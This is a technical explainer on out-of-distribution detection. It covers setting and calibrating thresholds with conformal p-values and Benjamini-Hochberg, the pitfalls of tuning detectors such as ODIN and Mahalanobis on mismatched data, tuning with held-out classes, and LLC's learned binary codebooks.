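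The guarantee holds because a familiar input's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks among the combined scores, so it lands in the top 50 with a probability of 5%. It doesn't depend on π, the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the detector. Even a score unrelated to whether an input is familiar would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would also detect only 5% of unfamiliar inputs.

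Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the new input itself. Without this correction, ten calibration examples would give a p-value of zero to any input that scores above all ten. This happens to one familiar input in 11, so the false-alarm rate would be 9% however small α was. With the correction, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, so at α = 5% the detector flags nothing until it has at least 19 calibration examples. According to *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025), the average false-alarm rate lies between $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor/(n+1)$ and α if the scores have no ties. For 100 calibration examples and α = 5%, that is between 4.95% and 5%.

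The direction of the inequality in the p-value formula depends on whether unfamiliar inputs get low or high scores. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) use low scores for unfamiliar inputs, so they count the calibration scores less than or equal to the new one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) use high scores for unfamiliar inputs but print the inequality for the opposite convention, so their formula, taken literally, would give the most unfamiliar inputs the highest p-values.

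The argument about ranks requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration examples and the new familiar input would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Examples used to train the classifier generally don't, because the network has already adapted to them. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) therefore describes the guarantee as relying on the split between training and calibration data.

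### How far the false-alarm rate can drift from its target

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. If that set has too few unusual examples, the threshold will be too low, and the detector will raise too many false alarms for as long as the operator keeps that threshold.

Bates and colleagues show that when scores have no ties, the false-alarm rate exactly follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor$. The table gives the range of false-alarm rates for the middle 95% of calibration sets.

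| Calibration examples | Target 5% | Target 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10.0% | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

With $n$ examples and a target false-alarm rate of $\alpha$, the relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, so a 1% target needs five times as many examples as a 5% target to reach the same relative error. This matters most when OOD inputs are rare, because operators then want a low false-alarm rate.

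Novello and colleagues checked the formula on house-number images, which are unusually plentiful. They made 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images. For each set, they aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10% and measured the actual rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. A beta distribution fitted to the 53 results had parameters very close to the predicted ones.

An operator who wants more than an average guarantee can use a stricter cut-off. With 999 calibration examples, flagging only inputs that score above the 41st-highest calibration score, instead of the 50th, keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. This guarantee applies to one cut-off chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues also derive adjusted p-values that hold at every cut-off at once, so the operator can look at the results before choosing. The adjusted p-values are higher. With 1,000 calibration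 examples and 90% confidence, one adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

### Limiting the share of flags that are false

A fixed false-alarm rate doesn't protect precision, which fell to 11% in the bell-curve example. If inputs arrive in batches, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can control the fraction of flags that are false instead. For a batch of $m$ inputs and a target of α, it works as follows:

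1. Compute the p-value of every input and sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th lowest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$.
3. Flag the $k$ inputs with the lowest p-values. If no $k$ qualifies, flag nothing.

In a batch of $m$ inputs, flagging every input with a p-value of at most $t$ produces at most about $mt$ false alarms on average, even if the whole batch is familiar. If the detector flags $k$ inputs at that cut-off, the fraction of false flags should be at most about $mt/k$. The procedure uses the largest $t$ that keeps this estimate at or below α.

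For a batch of ten inputs and α = 10%, the limit is 0.01 for the lowest p-value and rises by 0.01 for each next one, up to 0.10 for the highest. Suppose the p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and six values of 0.2 or more. The procedure flags the first four inputs, because the fourth p-value is below its limit of 0.04 and all later ones are above theirs. If another batch has a lowest p-value of 0.03 and the rest are 0.15 or more, the procedure flags nothing, because every p-value is above its limit. The procedure therefore flags an input with a p-value of 0.03 only when enough other inputs in the batch also have low p-values.

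The false discovery rate is the average fraction of flags that are false, counting a batch without flags as zero. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure keeps this rate at or below $(1-\pi)\alpha$, which never exceeds $\alpha$, so the operator doesn't need to know $\pi$. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, any flag is false, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the guarantee means that at most 10% of such batches produce any flags. A threshold at the 95th percentile would flag about 5% of the inputs in each of these batches.

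In very large batches with plenty of calibration data, a 10% target gives these results on the bell curves:

| | π = 1/2 | π = 1/6 | π = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | 1.91 | 2.56 | 4.12 |
| False-alarm rate | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| Hit rate | 54% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Precision | 95% | 92% | 90% |

The threshold now rises as OOD inputs become rarer, without anyone estimating their share. Precision stays at 90% or more, but at π = 1/100 the detector finds fewer than two of every 100 OOD inputs. No threshold on this score could find many more at that precision, because familiar inputs outnumber OOD ones except at the highest scores. Lowering the precision target to 50% would let the detector find 18% of OOD inputs, with about one false alarm for each one it finds.

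The procedure also needs a large calibration set when OOD inputs are rare. With 999 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. In a batch of 10,000 with a 10% target, the procedure could flag inputs only if at least 100 of them reached that value. At π = 1/100, only about two dozen would reach it, so the procedure would usually flag nothing. The cut-off in the last column of the table requires more than 50,000 calibration examples.

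All the p-values in a batch share one calibration set, so they tend to be too low or too high together. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this dependence the main challenge in controlling false discoveries. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee still holds under this dependence, but some other standard methods fail. One is Fisher's combination test, which pools the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any OOD inputs. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher test designed to raise false alarms on 5% of all-familiar batches raises them on 20.5%.

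The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee again holds only on average, so the fraction of false flags in a particular batch can be well above α. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the fraction itself, at all cut-offs at once.

Xue and colleagues also use Benjamini-Hochberg, but for a different purpose. They run each input through seven networks and apply the procedure to that input's seven p-values. If a flag from any one network were enough, and each network independently flagged 5% of familiar inputs, the system would flag 30% of them. With the procedure, the system accepted about 95% of CIFAR-10 images, as intended, and missed 3.8% of OOD images on average, compared with 11.1% for the best single-network method. The procedure controls the chance of flagging a familiar input, not the fraction of flags that are false, so precision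 still depends on π.

### Calibration examples that the classifier has already seen

Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, show how much reusing tuning data to set the threshold can reduce accuracy. They trained classifiers to recognise what users of a dialogue system want and to flag requests that fit none of the known categories. In one set-up, they chose the threshold on the same validation examples they had used to tune the classifier. In the other, they held back a third of the ID validation examples for choosing the threshold. The table gives the results on two datasets, one with 150 kinds of request and one with banking questions. Accuracy covers both the known categories and the unfamiliar requests.

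| Dataset | Score | AUROC, reused data | AUROC, held-out data | Accuracy, reused data | Accuracy, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 requests | Softmax | 96.5% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| 150 requests | Mahalanobis distance | 97.6% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| 150 requests | Cosine similarity | 97.4% | 97.4% | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| Banking | Softmax | 86.7% | 87.1% | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Banking | Mahalanobis distance | 90.6% | 90.4% | 44.3% | 83.7% |
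| Banking | Cosine similarity | 89.9% | 89.5% | 36.3% | 83.6% |

The AUROC hardly differs between the two set-ups, so the threshold caused the problem, not the ranking. The softmax score was barely affected. The other two scores measure how close an input is to known examples, and the examples used for tuning scored as much closer to these than new ones from the same categories did. Their thresholds were therefore too strict, and the detector flagged many ordinary requests.

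Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the validation examples. The cosine similarity results may have a simpler explanation. This score compares each input with the validation examples, so a validation example may have been matched with itself. That would explain the score's perfect AUROC on the reused validation data for all seven datasets.

Both set-ups also used OOD validation examples to choose the threshold, so neither tested a rule based on ID quantiles alone. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested such a rule in 96 settings with image, text and document data. With a target false-alarm rate of 10%, thresholds set on training data gave a rate of 19.4%, while thresholds set on held-out ID data gave 10.0%. Darrin and colleagues set their threshold on the training set, so their false-alarm rate may also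 exceed its target.

### When the familiar inputs change

Holding out data doesn't help if familiar inputs in deployment differ from those in the calibration set. Even a change in how often each class appears can change the false-alarm rate. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) set one threshold to accept 95% of ID images, then measured the false-alarm rate for each predicted class. For the maximum logit on CIFAR-10, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 8.8%.

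If the class with the 8.8% rate grows from 10% to 55% of familiar inputs and the others shrink in proportion, the overall false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6.9%. With 9,900 familiar inputs, that adds about 190 false alarms, more than the 100 OOD inputs present at π = 1%. An attacker could cause the same problem by submitting many images of that class.

Guarrera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, set to accept 95% of the ID images that receive that label. If the false-alarm rate is 5% in every class, the overall rate is also 5%, whatever the class mix. The table shows how unevenly a single threshold on the maximum logit worked across classes, and how class-wise thresholds changed the average fraction of OOD images missed.

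| ID data | Classes | False-alarm rates with one threshold | OOD missed, one threshold | OOD missed, class-wise thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.5% to 8.8% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 0% to 24.1% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0% to 16.2% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0% to 27.1% | 57% | 65% |

The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rows are for the WideResNet classifiers. Keeping the false-alarm rate stable usually leads to a few more misses, and on ImageNet it raises the miss rate by eight percentage points.

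The reported stability is probably overstated. With class-wise thresholds, the acceptance rates of the ten CIFAR-10 classes had a standard deviation of only 0.03 percentage points, but random variation alone would produce about 0.7 points on 1,000 new images per class. The thresholds were therefore probably tested on the images used to set them. Splitting the calibration data by class also makes each threshold less reliable. A class with 99 calibration examples could easily have a false-alarm rate anywhere from 2% to 10%, and a class with fewer than 19 has too few for a 5% conformal cut-off. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes remain a problem.

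Class-wise thresholds assume that the images within each class stay the same. If a new camera or a dirty lens changes them, the operator needs new calibration data, and the most plentiful source is the unlabelled stream of deployed inputs. Balachandran shows how to use it safely if the operator is willing to assume a maximum OOD share, $\pi_{\max}$. The detector flags only the highest-scoring fraction $\alpha(1-\pi_{\max})$ of the stream. With α = 5% and $\pi_{\max}$ = 10%, that is the top 4.5%. Even if every flag fell on a familiar input, the false-alarm rate would be at most 4.5/90, or 5%. (With finite data, the operator must also subtract a margin of error.)

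This protection lowers the hit rate, because real OOD inputs use up the quota. On the bell curves with a true OOD share of 10%, flagging the top 4.5% catches 36% of OOD inputs, compared with 64% for the ordinary 95% threshold. Balachandran also tested a version that estimates the maximum share from the stream. With a 10% target, its false-alarm rate averaged 4.2%, and it typically caught about two-thirds as many OOD inputs as a threshold set on labelled ID data would have.

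Some loss of this kind is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 5% of inputs are OOD and look exactly like the most unusual tenth of familiar inputs. The two groups make up 14.5% of the stream. The operator would see the same stream if there were no OOD inputs and unusual familiar inputs had become more common. To keep false alarms at 10% in that second case, the detector can flag at most 10% of the stream, which is 69% of the unusual-looking inputs. Because the streams are identical, it can't catch more than 69% of the OOD inputs in the first case either, although the original threshold would have caught all of them.

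## What if the validation set holds the wrong kind of unfamiliar example?

A validation set can have the right OOD share and still be misleading if its OOD examples differ from the ones that arrive later. In the bell-curve example, the best F1 threshold at π = 1/6 is 1.48, which catches 70% of OOD inputs and gives an F1 of 0.68. Suppose deployment also has π = 1/6, but its OOD inputs are subtler, with scores averaging 1 instead of 2. The same threshold then catches only 32% of them, and F1 drops to 0.38. The false-alarm rate stays at 6.9% because the familiar inputs haven't changed. Reweighting the validation examples can't fix this, because the OOD share was already right.

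The wrong kind of OOD example can affect the score as well as the threshold, because many scores, like ODIN's, have settings that people tune on OOD examples even when they set the threshold from ID data.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2019) introduced OD-test, which uses three datasets at a time. The first provides the ID data. The second provides the OOD validation examples, which determine the threshold and any other settings. The third provides the OOD test examples, which are new to the detector.

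They ran all 308 compatible combinations of seven image collections and two kinds of random noise. For comparison, they ran 46 ordinary tests in which the OOD validation and test examples came from the same dataset. ID and OOD examples had equal weight throughout, so their ratio never changed. Accuracy is therefore one minus the detection error, and random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The most direct approach, training a network to tell ID images from the OOD validation images, had the largest drop. The network was almost perfect on the two datasets it was trained on, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the OOD images came from a third. ODIN was the best method overall, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

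Methods with more freedom to fit the OOD validation examples generally lost the most performance. A single threshold can only be too high or too low, but a network with millions of weights can fit any difference between two datasets, including differences unrelated to unfamiliarity.

The wrong kind of validation example explains only some of ODIN's errors, though. Some datasets are hard to tell apart no matter what data is used for tuning, and every method did worse on larger and more varied images. Only the gap between the two-dataset and three-dataset results measures how much accuracy was lost by tuning on the wrong examples. Because OD-test fits the threshold on OOD examples too, its accuracy figures don't show whether a detector ranked the new images badly or ranked them well but used the wrong threshold.

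Shafaei and colleagues advise operators to collect the most varied OOD validation set they can and to pick a method unlikely to overfit it.

### An experiment in which the tuning images hardly mattered

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which proposed ODIN, had reached a more reassuring conclusion. ODIN divides the logits by a temperature before softmax and shifts every pixel by an amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift usually raises that probability more for ID images than for OOD ones. The paper's transfer experiment tuned the temperature and ε on 1,000 images from one OOD dataset, set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, and measured the misses on other OOD datasets.

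The table gives the percentage of OOD images missed with a DenseNet, one of the two networks. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scene photographs.

| OOD test images | Tuned on cropped LSUN | Tuned on any of six other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN | 12.6% | 6.3% |

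Although the six other datasets include two kinds of random noise, all six gave identical miss rates because they led to the same settings, a temperature of 1,000 and an ε of 0.0014. Cropped LSUN led to an ε of zero, which removed the pixel shift and roughly doubled the miss rate on three of the other datasets. On the second network, a Wide ResNet, the miss rate for resized Tiny ImageNet was between 25.5% and 27.9% with six of the tuning sets and 32.9% with cropped LSUN. The paper concludes that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant, which is fair for six of its seven datasets.

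This is compatible with OD-test. ODIN has only two settings that could be chosen badly, and in the transfer experiment its threshold came from ID data, while OD-test also fitted the threshold on OOD examples. The transfer experiment also covered a narrow range of OOD images, all either noise or photographs of everyday scenes and objects.

Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, tried a wider range. They compared ODIN with the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from each class's average features. The detector combines these measurements from several layers of the network, using weights tuned on OOD data. The table gives the AUROC for a DenseNet with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. "Same" means the tuning images came from the test dataset, and "other" averages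 the results of tuning on different datasets.

| OOD test images | Softmax, no tuning | ODIN, same | ODIN, other | Mahalanobis, same | Mahalanobis, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 92.7% | 97.2% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| iSUN | 93.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 93.3% |
| House numbers | 90.3% | 95.1% | 89.8% | 98.9% | 82.9% |
| Food photographs | 89.9% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 80.4% | 73.1% |

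(The caption for the "other" results describes the rows as tuning datasets. But the softmax score has no settings, and its figures match its results on each test dataset, so the rows must be test datasets.)

When ODIN's tuning images come from a different source than the test images, it loses less than one point on the kinds of image in the original experiment. On house numbers it loses more than five points and ends up slightly below the plain softmax score, so an operator would have done better not to tune anything. The Mahalanobis detector is far more fragile. Its result on house numbers has a standard deviation of 28 points across runs and tuning sets, so some of the detectors must have ranked the images worse than guessing.

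The best tuning set also depended on which unfamiliar images the detector had to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, tuning the Mahalanobis detector on scene photographs or noise worked best for detecting Tiny ImageNet images, while tuning it on handwritten digits or printed letters worked best for detecting pictures of clothing.

### The wrong examples can also pick the wrong score

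People often use OOD validation examples to choose which score to deploy. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can fail badly, using two toy datasets that each have two classes of points in a plane. The paper compares the softmax score of a linear classifier with the distance to the nearest training point.

- In the first dataset, the OOD points lie far from the training data and far from the boundary between the classes. The classifier is more confident about them than about any ID point, so softmax has an AUROC of 0%, while distance has 100%.
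- In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, next to a few stray ID points. Softmax now has an AUROC of 100%, and distance has 32.5%.

An operator who validated on the first kind of OOD point would have seen a perfect score, but the detector would then have scored worse than guessing on the second kind.

Results on real images were less extreme but still inconsistent. Across 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, the Mahalanobis detector had a higher AUROC than ODIN on 12 pairs when neither used OOD tuning data, and on 11 when both did. With only a tenth of the ID training data, it had the higher AUROC on 3 pairs without tuning data and 6 with it. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is too broad a problem for one method to perform best in every case.

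### Choosing the settings without OOD examples

One way to avoid the problem is to choose a score's settings from ID data. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues fix the temperature at 1,000, because higher values add little, and choose the pixel shift size ε that gives ID validation images the highest total score. They argue that a large rise for ID images should be enough to separate them from OOD images, whose scores tend to rise less. But because the rule uses no OOD images, it can't distinguish a shift that raises only ID scores from one that raises ID and OOD scores equally.

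Techapanurak and colleagues instead remove the settings that need tuning. They replace the network's last layer with one that computes the cosine of the angle between an input's features and a learned direction for each class, and use the largest cosine as the score. On the DenseNet, this score reached an AUROC of 99.1% on house numbers and 94.0% on food photographs, better than either tuned detector in the table. The new layer requires retraining and lowers classification accuracy from 95.1% to 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0% to 75.7% on CIFAR-100. With both approaches, the operator still has to choose a threshold.

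### Using held-out classes as simulated OOD data

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose a method for tuning any detector that has adjustable settings. To show why it is needed, they first tuned several recent detectors on different OOD datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. Each detector's FPR95 varied so much with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change.

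Their method makes its own OOD examples by hiding some of the training classes from the network. Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez used a similar idea to find a starting threshold for new digits. For a training set with $n$ classes, the full procedure is:

1. Pick $M$ classes at random as simulated OOD data and train a new network on the other $n-M$ classes.
2. Repeat this with different random choices until there are $N$ networks, each with its own hidden classes.
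3. For each network, draw $S$ balanced samples of simulated ID and OOD images.
4. Search for the detector settings $\phi$ with the highest average AUROC over all networks and samples.
5. Do all of this for several values of $M$. Draw fresh samples for each, recompute the average AUROC, and keep the settings from the best $M$.
6. Use those settings with the original network, which was trained on all $n$ classes.

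In symbols, step 4 finds

$$\phi_M = \arg\max_\phi \; \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{S} \text{AUROC}(\phi;\, f_i, D_{ij})$$

where $f_i$ is the $i$-th network and $D_{ij}$ its $j$-th sample. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a model to the results so far and uses it to decide which settings to try next. Averaging over many networks keeps the settings from depending on one lucky or unlucky choice of hidden classes.

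If $M$ is too small, the hidden classes represent the range of possible OOD inputs poorly, but if it is too large, the networks trained without those classes differ too much from the one the operator will deploy.

Mondal and colleagues expect the hidden classes to be hard cases, since they come from the same collection of images as the ID classes. They hypothesise that a detector tuned on hard cases will also catch easier ones.

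### Hidden classes compared with noise and altered images

Two simpler ways of making OOD tuning data served as baselines. The first uses images of pure Gaussian noise. The second changes each pixel of ID images slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, a standard way of making adversarial examples. Mondal and colleagues present this as new to OOD detection, but Techapanurak and colleagues note that the Mahalanobis detector's creators had already suggested it. Each baseline has a strength setting, which Mondal and colleagues chose the same way as $M$.

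They tested five detectors. The most flexible, PLF, passes each feature in the network's next-to-last layer through a function made of three straight segments, then computes the energy score from the result. It has seven settings. These are its AUROCs, averaged over the five or six OOD test sets for each network:

| ID data and network | Tuned on noise | Tuned on adversarial images | Tuned on hidden classes |
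|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.0% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 81.5% | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, MobileNet-V2 | 80.0% | 77.8% | 80.8% |

(ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet, and ImageNet-200 is a version with 200 classes.)

PLF did best when tuned on hidden classes in 22 of the 27 individual comparisons, including three of the five for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. Tuning on noise sometimes gave very poor results. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it led to an AUROC of 51.8% on handwritten digits, barely better than guessing. But noise worked best for detecting texture images with ResNet-50, at 95.4% compared with 90.3% for hidden classes.

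The advantage shrinks for detectors with fewer settings. VRA, which has three, did best with hidden classes in 17 of the 27 comparisons. ReAct and ASH, which have one each, did so in 13 and 4. This fits OD-test, where unrepresentative tuning data hurt the most flexible methods most.

### Hidden classes compared with real OOD data

OpenOOD supplies real OOD images for tuning, and it divides its test sets into near-OOD, which resemble the ID data, and far-OOD, which are clearly different. Here are PLF's average AUROCs with the two kinds of tuning data:

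| ID data | Near-OOD, real data | Near-OOD, hidden classes | Far-OOD, real data | Far-OOD, hidden classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 92.7% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8% | 80.9% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 82.2% | 82.7% | 93.2% | 90.0% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.8% | 78.1% | 95.3% | 91.9% |

Mondal and colleagues call the results generally comparable, which is true on average, but the differences follow a pattern. On both ImageNet datasets, hidden classes helped with near-OOD images and hurt with far-OOD ones, so tuning on hard cases didn't fully carry over to easy ones. For ImageNet-1K, the detector ranked a far-OOD image below an ID image 8.1% of the time instead of 4.7%.

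The comparison somewhat favours the real data because, for the ImageNet classifiers, the real tuning images came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the three far-OOD test sets. An operator can't count on having tuning images from the same source as the inputs the detector will receive.

The rule for choosing $M$ may account for part of the gap. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, the rule led to hiding 150 classes, but hiding 50 would have given PLF a higher AUROC on both near-OOD images (78.3%) and far-OOD images (93.3%). Because the fresh samples in step 5 come from the same hidden classes, they can reveal settings that overfit particular images, but not settings that fit the hidden classes at the expense of other kinds of OOD input.

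### The cost of retraining, and the missing threshold

The method needs $N$ new networks for every value of $M$:

| ID data | Values of $M$ tried | Networks for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| ImageNet-200 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| ImageNet-1K | 6 | 5 | 30 |

Mondal and colleagues report that each experiment took roughly 30 minutes on a workstation with Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. If that is the time for one network, the 50 CIFAR-10 networks would take about 25 hours. Thirty minutes is almost certainly too short to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K from scratch, which normally takes days on such a machine. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that the method would require a lot of computation for large language models and for networks that label every pixel of an image.

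An operator could avoid most of this training by fixing $M$ in advance. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, PLF's average AUROC stayed between 85.1% and 87.3% for every $M$ from 50 to 300, so five networks might do almost as well as 30. The operator can also use the same networks to tune several detectors, because training them doesn't depend on the detector.

After the retraining, the operator has a tuned score that ranks inputs better, but still has no threshold. The natural next step is to set an ID-quantile threshold using the tuned score and the original network. This has to come after the tuning because changing the settings changes the scores.

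A threshold set on the simulated data may not suit deployment, even though that data contains labelled examples of both kinds. The simulated scores come from networks with fewer classes than the deployed one, and the energy score adds up a term for every class, so its scale can differ between them. The procedure also takes its simulated ID images from each network's training data, which makes them look more familiar than new ID images would. Finally, the samples are balanced between ID and OOD, so a threshold that maximised F1 on them would suit an OOD share of 50%.

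## How can a learned codebook flag unfamiliar inputs without a threshold?

An operator who tunes a detector on hidden classes still has to choose a threshold. Some classifiers don't need one because they describe each input with a string of bits instead of a score. Each known class has its own string, and the classifier flags any input whose string matches none of these.

Suppose a toy classifier describes cats, dogs and trucks with 4-bit strings. Of the 16 possible strings, three are class codes, which make up the codebook, and the other 13 are unassigned.

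| Class | Class code |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1100 |
| Dog | 1110 |
| Truck | 0001 |

The string that the network computes for a particular input is its instance code. To compare it with a class code, we count the bits in which the two differ, which is their Hamming distance. Here are three inputs decoded by hand:

| Input | Instance code | Distance to cat, dog, truck | Nearest code | Exact-match rule |
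|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog (ID) | 1110 | 1, 0, 4 | Dog | Accept as dog |
| Blurred truck (ID) | 0101 | 2, 3, 1 | Truck | Flag |
| House number (OOD) | 0110 | 2, 1, 3 | Dog | Flag |

Nearest-code decoding assigns each input to the class with the nearest code. It labels the blurred truck correctly but calls the house number a dog, because some class is always nearest. The exact-match rule accepts an input only if its code equals a class code in every bit, so it correctly flags the house number but also wrongly flags the truck. Both inputs are one bit away from a class code, so no rule based only on this distance could get both right.

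The exact-match rule needs no validation set, so it avoids the errors that come from tuning a threshold for F1 on a validation set with the wrong OOD share.

### Learning the class codes

Kusupati, Wallingford and colleagues built a detector of this kind in *LLC*. Their method trains an image classifier in two phases, using only labelled images of known classes. The first phase finds the class codes, and the second trains the network to output them. The notation is:

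- $F(x;\theta)$ is the list of $d$ features that a network with weights $\theta$ computes for an image $x$. For ResNet-50, the network in the main experiments, $d$ is 2,048.
- $P$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $d$ columns, where $k$ is the number of bits. The product $u(x) = P\,F(x;\theta)$ therefore has one number per bit.
- $C$ is a matrix of real numbers with a row for each of the $L$ classes and a column for each bit.
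- $B$ replaces every number with its sign, +1 for zero or more and −1 otherwise.

The code of class $\ell$ is $B(C_\ell)$, where $C_\ell$ is row $\ell$ of $C$, and the instance code of $x$ is $B(u(x))$. (In the toy codebook, 1 stands for +1 and 0 for −1.) Phase 1 solves

$$\min_{C,\,P,\,\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(B(C)\,u(x_i);\;y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $n$ training images and $y_i$ is its class. The product $B(C)\,u(x_i)$ is a list of logits, one per class. To get the logit of a class, we take the $k$ numbers in $u$, flip the sign of those where the class code has −1, and add them up. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual one for classifiers, minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct class.

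Training normally adjusts each number in the direction that lowers the loss, but the sign function blocks this. Changing a number in $C$ from 0.03 to 0.02 doesn't change its sign, so the loss stays the same and its slope with respect to that number is zero. LLC avoids this problem with the straight-through estimator, which uses the sign function when computing the logits but treats it as the identity when computing the slope. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, credit the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They call the estimate clearly biased, but say it has the right sign when there is only one layer of such units.

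Suppose the cat and dog classes share the code 1110 early in training, and the number behind the cat's third bit is 0.03. A photograph of a cat gives $u = (1.5,\ 2.0,\ -0.8,\ -1.0)$. Both classes get a logit of 3.7, so each has a probability of about 50%. The slope for the cat's third bit is the error in the cat's probability times the third output, $(0.5 - 1) \times (-0.8) = 0.4$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the number drops by 0.04 to −0.01, and the cat's code becomes 1100. The same step raises the number behind the dog's third bit by 0.04, so the dog's code stays 1110 and the two codes now differ in the third bit.

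Classes can share a code, but sharing raises the loss. Two classes with the same code always get the same logit, so neither can have a probability above 50%, and every image of either class has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. The 1,000 ImageNet classes ended up with 1,000 distinct codes when codes had 20 bits, and 990 when they had 15.

The codes also reflect how similar the classes are. When Kusupati and colleagues grouped the codes of the first 50 ImageNet classes by similarity, the grouping separated birds from amphibians and put lizards near crocodiles. Individual bits didn't correspond to attributes a person would easily recognise.

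### Learning to output the codes

Phase 1 rewards the network for giving the correct class the highest logit. The network can do this without getting every bit right. Suppose a photograph of a dog gives $u = (5,\ 4,\ 1,\ 0.5)$. The logits are 7.5 for cat, 9.5 for dog and −9.5 for truck, so the classifier picks dog with a probability of 88%. But all four outputs are positive, so the instance code is 1111, and the exact-match rule would flag the image.

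Phase 2 keeps the codebook fixed and trains the network on each bit separately:

$$\min_{P,\,\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\text{BCE}\big(\sigma(u_j(x_i));\;b_{ij}\big), \qquad b_{ij} = \frac{B(C_{y_i,j})+1}{2}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is bit $j$ of the correct class's code, rewritten as 0 or 1. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the network's output into a probability that the bit is 1. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the bit's correct value. For the photograph of the dog, the four bits have losses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.31 and 0.97. The network gets the fourth bit wrong, and that bit accounts for most of the total loss, so training mainly pushes the fourth output down towards the correct side of zero.

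This phase starts from the phase 1 network and takes about 25 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for phase 1. Neither objective refers to unassigned codes or unfamiliar inputs. LLC has spare codes because extra bits make the codebook easier to learn. Ten bits would be enough to give 1,000 classes different codes, but LLC uses 20.

### Correcting errors or detecting them

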